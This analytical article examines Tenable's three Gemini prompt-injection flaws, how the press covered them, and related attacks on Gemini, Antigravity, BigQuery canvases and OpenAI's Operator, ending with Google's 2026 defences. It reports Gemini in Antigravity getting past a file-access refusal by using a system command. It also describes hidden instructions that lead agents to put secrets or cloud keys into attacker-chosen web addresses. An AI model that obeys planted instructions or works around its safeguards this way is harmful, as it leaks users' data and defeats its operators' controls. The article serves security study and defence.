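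Much of the technical content in the September post was already public. Tenable (2025) had released its Cloud Assist advisory on 19 March, and Liv Matan had presented that flaw at a conference on 1 July. The advisory on search personalization followed on 25 July. The post gave the three flaws a common name and explained how the researchers had looked for a way around Google's defences.

### When the browsing advisory came out

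The browsing advisory was probably public by the middle of July. Its log of the correspondence with Google ends on 19 June, so the finished text cannot be older than that. Tenable also keeps a list of its advisories, apparently in order of release, and the browsing flaw comes between two others that help to date it:

- The one before it is Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution*, about a tool for testing connections between AI models and other software. Anthropic confirmed its fix on 13 June.
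- The one after it is Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). Tenable told OpenAI that it would publish this one on 14 July.

Matan's report to Google was 90 days old on 15 July, which fits the usual waiting period before disclosure. The order of a list is only indirect evidence, but if the inference is right, Tenable's test prompt was online for about eleven weeks before the trade press wrote about it. By then the prompt no longer worked on Gemini, though anyone could have adapted it for another company's assistant.

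The ChatGPT flaw also suggests one way a victim might have received such a prompt. A link to ChatGPT's website could contain a prompt, which the site submitted as soon as someone opened the link, so an attacker didn't have to persuade anyone to paste it. Tenable reported this to OpenAI on 15 April, the day before Matan wrote to Google about the browsing tool. Tenable does not claim that Gemini's website accepted prompts in the same way. If Gemini's website had done so, a single click could have delivered the browsing prompt as though the user had typed it.

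### Exaggerations in the coverage

According to the press release's headline, the flaws could have let hackers steal data "from millions", but the release gives no number of people at risk. The Cloud Assist flaw affected only organizations that had enabled the tool, and the search attack affected only people who had chosen an experimental model. The browsing tool was part of the ordinary assistant, so if the headline is true of any of the three flaws, it is true of this one. The number of Gemini users is only an upper limit on the number at risk, because an attacker had to get the prompt into each victim's conversation, and Gemini had little to send about people who had saved nothing.

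Hackread's *Google Patches "Gemini Trifecta" Vulnerabilities in Gemini AI Suite* (2025) calls all three flaws "critical", but Tenable rated the browsing flaw High and the others Medium. Tenable does have a Critical rating, which it gave in 2025 to two flaws in Looker Studio, Google's reporting tool, that let an attacker run database commands across customers' accounts without the victim clicking anything. Hackread may have used the word loosely, but readers who know security ratings would take it as a formal rating.

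SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* wrongly describes the browsing tool as one that performs tasks "using the context of open tabs and browsing history". That sounds like Gemini in Chrome, whereas Tenable describes a tool that fetches live web content and summarizes it. Readers could easily conclude that the attack exposed the victim's open tabs, which Tenable neither tested nor claimed. Tenable may have contributed to the mistake by referring to the "Chrome search history" in its account of the search attack, although the planted searches went into the history of the victim's Google account.

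SecurityWeek also reports that all three methods needed "little to no social engineering", which means tricking people into helping an attacker. Tenable made a similar claim, but only about the log and search attacks. On its own, the browsing leak depended on older routes, such as a pasted prompt or a malicious web page, which Tenable wrote typically do require social engineering.

The press release itself wrongly lists "location history" among the data at risk. Tenable's advisory and blog post mention only the user's location, and neither shows Gemini sending a location history. A record of where somebody has been over months is far more sensitive than the name of a city.

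### Whether anyone used the attack

None of this coverage reports an attack on a real user, and the only victim Tenable describes is the mock one. The Hacker News wrote about what could have happened "if successfully exploited", and the press release uses similar conditional wording.

This is weak evidence that nobody tried. A user who received an ordinary summary had no reason to report anything, and security software on the user's computer would most likely have recorded nothing. Google had the best chance of finding past attacks in its records, but its one-sentence statement about the fix does not mention searching them. Still, there are reasons to think attacks were rare. A random user's saved facts are worth little to a criminal, and ordinary scam emails are easier to send.

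In a December 2025 essay, Rehberger warned against taking comfort from such silence. Willison, in *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”*, quotes him as writing that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Rehberger borrowed the idea from Diane Vaughan's work on organizations that ignore safety rules without consequence until doing so seems normal to them. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger has been partly blamed on this kind of failure.

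According to the press release, users did not need to do anything because Google had fixed all three flaws. This was true for preventing further leaks through the browsing tool, but the fixes did not help users find out whether their details had already leaked.

### Who could have followed Tenable's advice

The press release has four recommendations for security teams. Only two could have stopped or revealed the browsing leak directly, and hardly any security team was in a position to carry those out:

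| Recommendation | Likely effect on the browsing leak | Who could have acted |
|--|--|--|
| Treat AI features as active attack surfaces | Indirect, by making people more careful about what they save | Employers and users |
| Audit logs, search histories and integrations | None, unless the attacker had planted the prompt in the search history | Users |
| Monitor for unusual tool calls and outbound requests | Could have revealed the leak, or stopped it if the monitor could block a request | Google; users could only look at "Show thinking" afterwards |
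| Test AI services against prompt injection | Could have found the flaw, as Tenable's own test did | Google and outside researchers |

Google's March 2025 expansion of saved information excluded Workspace and Education accounts, so the people at risk were mostly using personal accounts, which have no security team. An employee might well have told a personal Gemini account about a confidential project, and the employer could not have seen Gemini's tool calls.

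SiliconANGLE also reports Tenable's advice to clean inputs, validate the context that a model receives and monitor tool calls strictly. These measures could have worked, but only Google could have added them to its assistant. The recommendations make more sense for Cloud Assist, where administrators can search their own logs for browser names that contain a paragraph of English text.

Tenable also has a commercial interest here. In its blog post, it advises organizations to find out which AI tools they use and enforce strict policies on them, then directs readers to its own AI security products. This helps explain why a flaw in a consumer assistant came with instructions for corporate security staff, though it doesn't make the advice bad. The most practical advice for ordinary users came from Hackread, which told them to be careful about what they share with any AI tool.

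### Calendar invitations

Hackread also quotes Itay Ravia, head of the security research group Aim Labs, who called such flaws "intrinsic weaknesses in the way today's agents are built". He expected them to resurface on different platforms until companies widely deploy runtime protections, which are checks that run while an agent is working.

A related set of attacks on Gemini was already public when he said this. Nassi, Cohen and Yair, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, had shown that a Google Calendar invitation could contain instructions for Gemini. An attacker only has to send the invitation. The instructions stay in the victim's calendar until the victim asks Gemini for help and it reads them. Emails and shared Google Docs could also carry such instructions, according to The Decoder's *Attackers can hijack Google Gemini with a simple prompt*.

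Most of the demonstrated results were actions by Gemini, which deleted calendar events, opened the windows of an apartment, switched on a boiler and streamed video of the user over Zoom. The researchers' results also include two leaks "via the browser", one of a user's emails and one of the user's location.

This wording suggests that Gemini made a browser on the victim's own device open a web address containing the stolen text. A website can estimate a visitor's location from the device's network address, so just opening the page would reveal a rough location. In Tenable's attack, the model had to write the location into the web address. Both attacks send data out by getting Gemini to open a web address that the attacker chose. The calendar attack took more valuable data, because emails can contain almost anything.

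It also began with outside material, unlike Tenable's published test. The two attacks used different functions of Gemini, so the result doesn't prove that Tenable's prompt would have worked from a web page. But it weakens the claim that Google's defences generally stopped planted text from causing a leak.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, 2025) reports that 73% of the kinds of attack the researchers analyzed posed a High to Critical risk to users, by their own assessment. After they told Google and it deployed dedicated mitigations, they concluded that the risk could fall to between Very Low and Medium. The same team produced both sets of ratings, but Google and Tenable published no comparable outside reassessment of the browsing fix.

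These attacks only weakly support Ravia's prediction. The paper appeared on 16 August 2025, two months after Google fixed the browsing leak, but Google had already responded to the findings, so the researchers may well have done their tests while the browsing leak was still open. In that case, Gemini had two similar leaks at the same time, and the second was not a recurrence.

### Antigravity

The case most like the browsing leak came in November 2025 in Antigravity, a new Google programming tool in which Gemini can read a project's files, run commands and use a web browser. In a 25 November entry, Willison describes an attack on Antigravity that the security company PromptArmor had demonstrated.

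PromptArmor wrote a web page presented as a guide to connecting a program to some Oracle business software. The page also contained instructions for Gemini, in text too small for a person to notice. The instructions described a service that would supposedly help the programmer visualize the project. To use it, Gemini had to collect samples of the code and the keys to the programmer's Amazon cloud account, put them into a web address and have a second agent, called the browser subagent, open the address.

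The method is almost the same as Tenable's, including the placeholders in the address and the pretext of an ordinary task. But PromptArmor's instructions came from a web page that the agent read while working, so this was a full indirect attack. The theft was also more serious, because someone with the keys to a cloud account may be able to use its servers at the owner's expense or read the data stored there.

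One of the two safeguards that failed was Antigravity's default refusal to open files that the programmer has excluded from version control, which often contain passwords and keys. When Gemini ran into this refusal, it reasoned that a system command might still read the file, and used one. The rule applied only to the file-opening tools, so getting around it took no special skill.

The second safeguard was a list of websites that the browser could visit. Such a list protects data only if outsiders cannot receive messages through any of the sites, but the default list included a service where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. Google had made a similar mistake in 2023 with Bard's permitted image sources.

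A week earlier, another researcher had reported an older kind of leak in Antigravity, through Markdown images. Google had closed that route in its chat products between 2023 and 2024. According to the researcher, Google classified the report as intended behavior.

Google was more open about the browser agent's problems. Willison, citing a post by Rehberger, reports that Google's page for outside researchers listed data exfiltration and malicious code execution through the agent as "known issues". Google said it was working on fixes, and reports of these problems did not qualify for a bounty. In June it had paid Matan for finding much the same kind of leak in the Gemini assistant.

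The listing warns programmers and saves Google from paying repeatedly for one weakness. However, Google released the product while the weakness was open, and researchers had less reason to look for variants that a fix might miss. The listing also makes Ravia's prediction look fairly good, since Google already knew about the problem.

Programmers could protect themselves because they controlled the environment in which their coding agents worked, whereas users of the Gemini assistant had no such control over its browsing tool. Willison advised programmers to give agents only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief would gain little. In August 2026, after an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code, Rehberger recommended running unattended agents in an isolated environment, restricting their network connections and keeping credentials out of their reach.

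### BigQuery Canvas

On 16 December 2025, Tenable reported a leak that did not use a web address. BigQuery is Google's service for storing and analyzing large amounts of data, and a canvas is a workspace in it that several people can share. A canvas can have a Gemini assistant, and the canvas's creator can give the assistant standing instructions.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* explains how an attacker could write instructions telling the assistant to ignore the user's request and fetch data from a particular table that belongs to the victim. The attacker then shares the canvas with the victim, who may work for a different organization. The interface does not display the instructions, and the assistant appears to have access only to the attacker's data. When the victim sends any message, even a greeting, the assistant queries the table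 with the victim's access and puts the result into the shared canvas.

Even if the victim noticed the strange answer and left without saving, the attacker could save the same canvas from another session. The attacker's screen reported that saving had failed, but Google's server had stored the victim's data, and the attacker could see it after reloading the page.

In both the canvas attack and the browsing leak, an attacker's text makes Gemini use a tool on the victim's behalf, and the model handles data that the attacker could not reach directly. In the browsing leak, the data left when Gemini's browsing tool contacted an outside server. The canvas attack kept everything on Google's own systems and relied on a shared document that the attacker could read. Google DeepMind's earlier calendar experiment had used a similar route. Checking web addresses would not stop the canvas attack or the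 calendar one.

The saving bug was an ordinary software error that Google could presumably have fixed without changing the model. The fix would have protected victims who left without saving, but not those who saved the canvas because they hadn't realized what was in it.

Google rated the flaw S1 a week after the report. If lower numbers mean greater severity, as is usual, this was one level worse than the browsing leak's S2. Google paid a bounty on 27 January 2026 and planned to release a fix by 6 March. On 10 March, it told Tenable that it was validating the fix, and on 18 March, 92 days after the report, it said that it had added a warning for users. Tenable lists this warning as the only solution.

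A warning is a weaker remedy than the one for the browsing leak, although the canvas flaw had the higher rating. It may deter a cautious person from using an assistant that a stranger has set up, but the assistant can still fetch the data if the person goes ahead. People share canvases to work together, so some will have good reasons to dismiss the message. Google may have judged that it could not block such queries without also blocking honest ones, because fetching a colleague's data on request is a normal use of the assistant. Tenable's log for the canvas flaw records no retest, unlike its log for the browsing flaw.

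Tenable lists another leak through a Google assistant in the second half of 2025. The flaw, which Tenable rated High, exposed other customers' data through Conversational Analytics, the Looker Studio feature that answers questions about data in a chat. Tenable also lists two High-rated Looker Studio leaks that used images and hyperlinks, the two routes Google had worked hard to close in its chatbots. These two leaks may not have involved an AI model, since their titles don't mention one and data can leak through images and links without one.

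### Google's defences in April 2026

On 2 April 2026, Google's generative AI security team published a fuller account of how the company responds to such attacks, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). The post covers Gemini in Workspace products such as Gmail and Docs, but not Antigravity or BigQuery.

Google collects attacks from four sources: its own staff who try to break the products, automated programs that do the same, outside researchers in its rewards program, and published attacks. Security staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know it and assign it to a team. A system called Simula then generates variations, which Google uses to train and test its defences. Gavish reports that the new process generates 75% more of this artificial data, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks get through.

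The change most relevant to the browsing leak is a central Policy Engine, which governs what Google calls deterministic defences. These are fixed rules, so they don't depend on a model recognizing an attack. Gavish lists rules on tool calls, cleaning web addresses and tool chaining (presumably using one tool after another). The defences also include user confirmation. Staff can change the rules through a configuration update, which is much faster than retraining a model, and can quickly block a specific attack by matching its text.

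How these rules would have handled Tenable's prompt depends on details that Google has not published:

- A chaining rule could stop Gemini from opening a new address after it has read an untrusted page. This is the indirect version of the attack. But a pasted prompt needed only one tool call, so there was no chain to block.
- Address cleaning would work against both versions if it covers the addresses in tool calls. In June 2025, Google described cleaning only for addresses in Gemini's replies.
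- A rule on individual tool calls could require confirmation before Gemini opens an address that it has filled in itself. This would also cover both versions.
- Matching the text of a known attack would stop exact copies, and an attacker could get around it by rewording the prompt.

Confirmation rules can also have gaps. Willison describes a case from February 2025 involving Operator, an OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser. Operator tended to ask before submitting a form, but Rehberger got around this with a page that sent text to its own server as the agent typed, before any form was submitted. Google's designers likewise have to foresee every action that can send data, including those that look like reading or typing.

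Google combines fixed rules with defences that learn. It retrains its classifiers on the artificial attacks and tests them on examples kept out of the training. It also rewrites the instructions for the models that check for attacks and trains Gemini itself to ignore planted commands. To measure the effect of a change, Google runs simulated attacks on Workspace apps with and without it. This is a sound way to compare two versions, and testing the whole product is an improvement on DeepMind's 2025 figures, which were for the model alone. But Gavish publishes no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the defences help. Variations on known attacks can also make a defence look better than it is, as DeepMind found when it tested Gemini 2.5 with attacks developed against an older model. The automated attackers, which repeatedly rework their texts, are a better test of what a determined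 person would do.

Gavish states that Gemini has become "significantly more adept" at disregarding injected instructions, but that indirect prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". According to Gavish, models are becoming more sophisticated, acting more often on their own and reading a wider range of material, all of which gives attackers new things to try.
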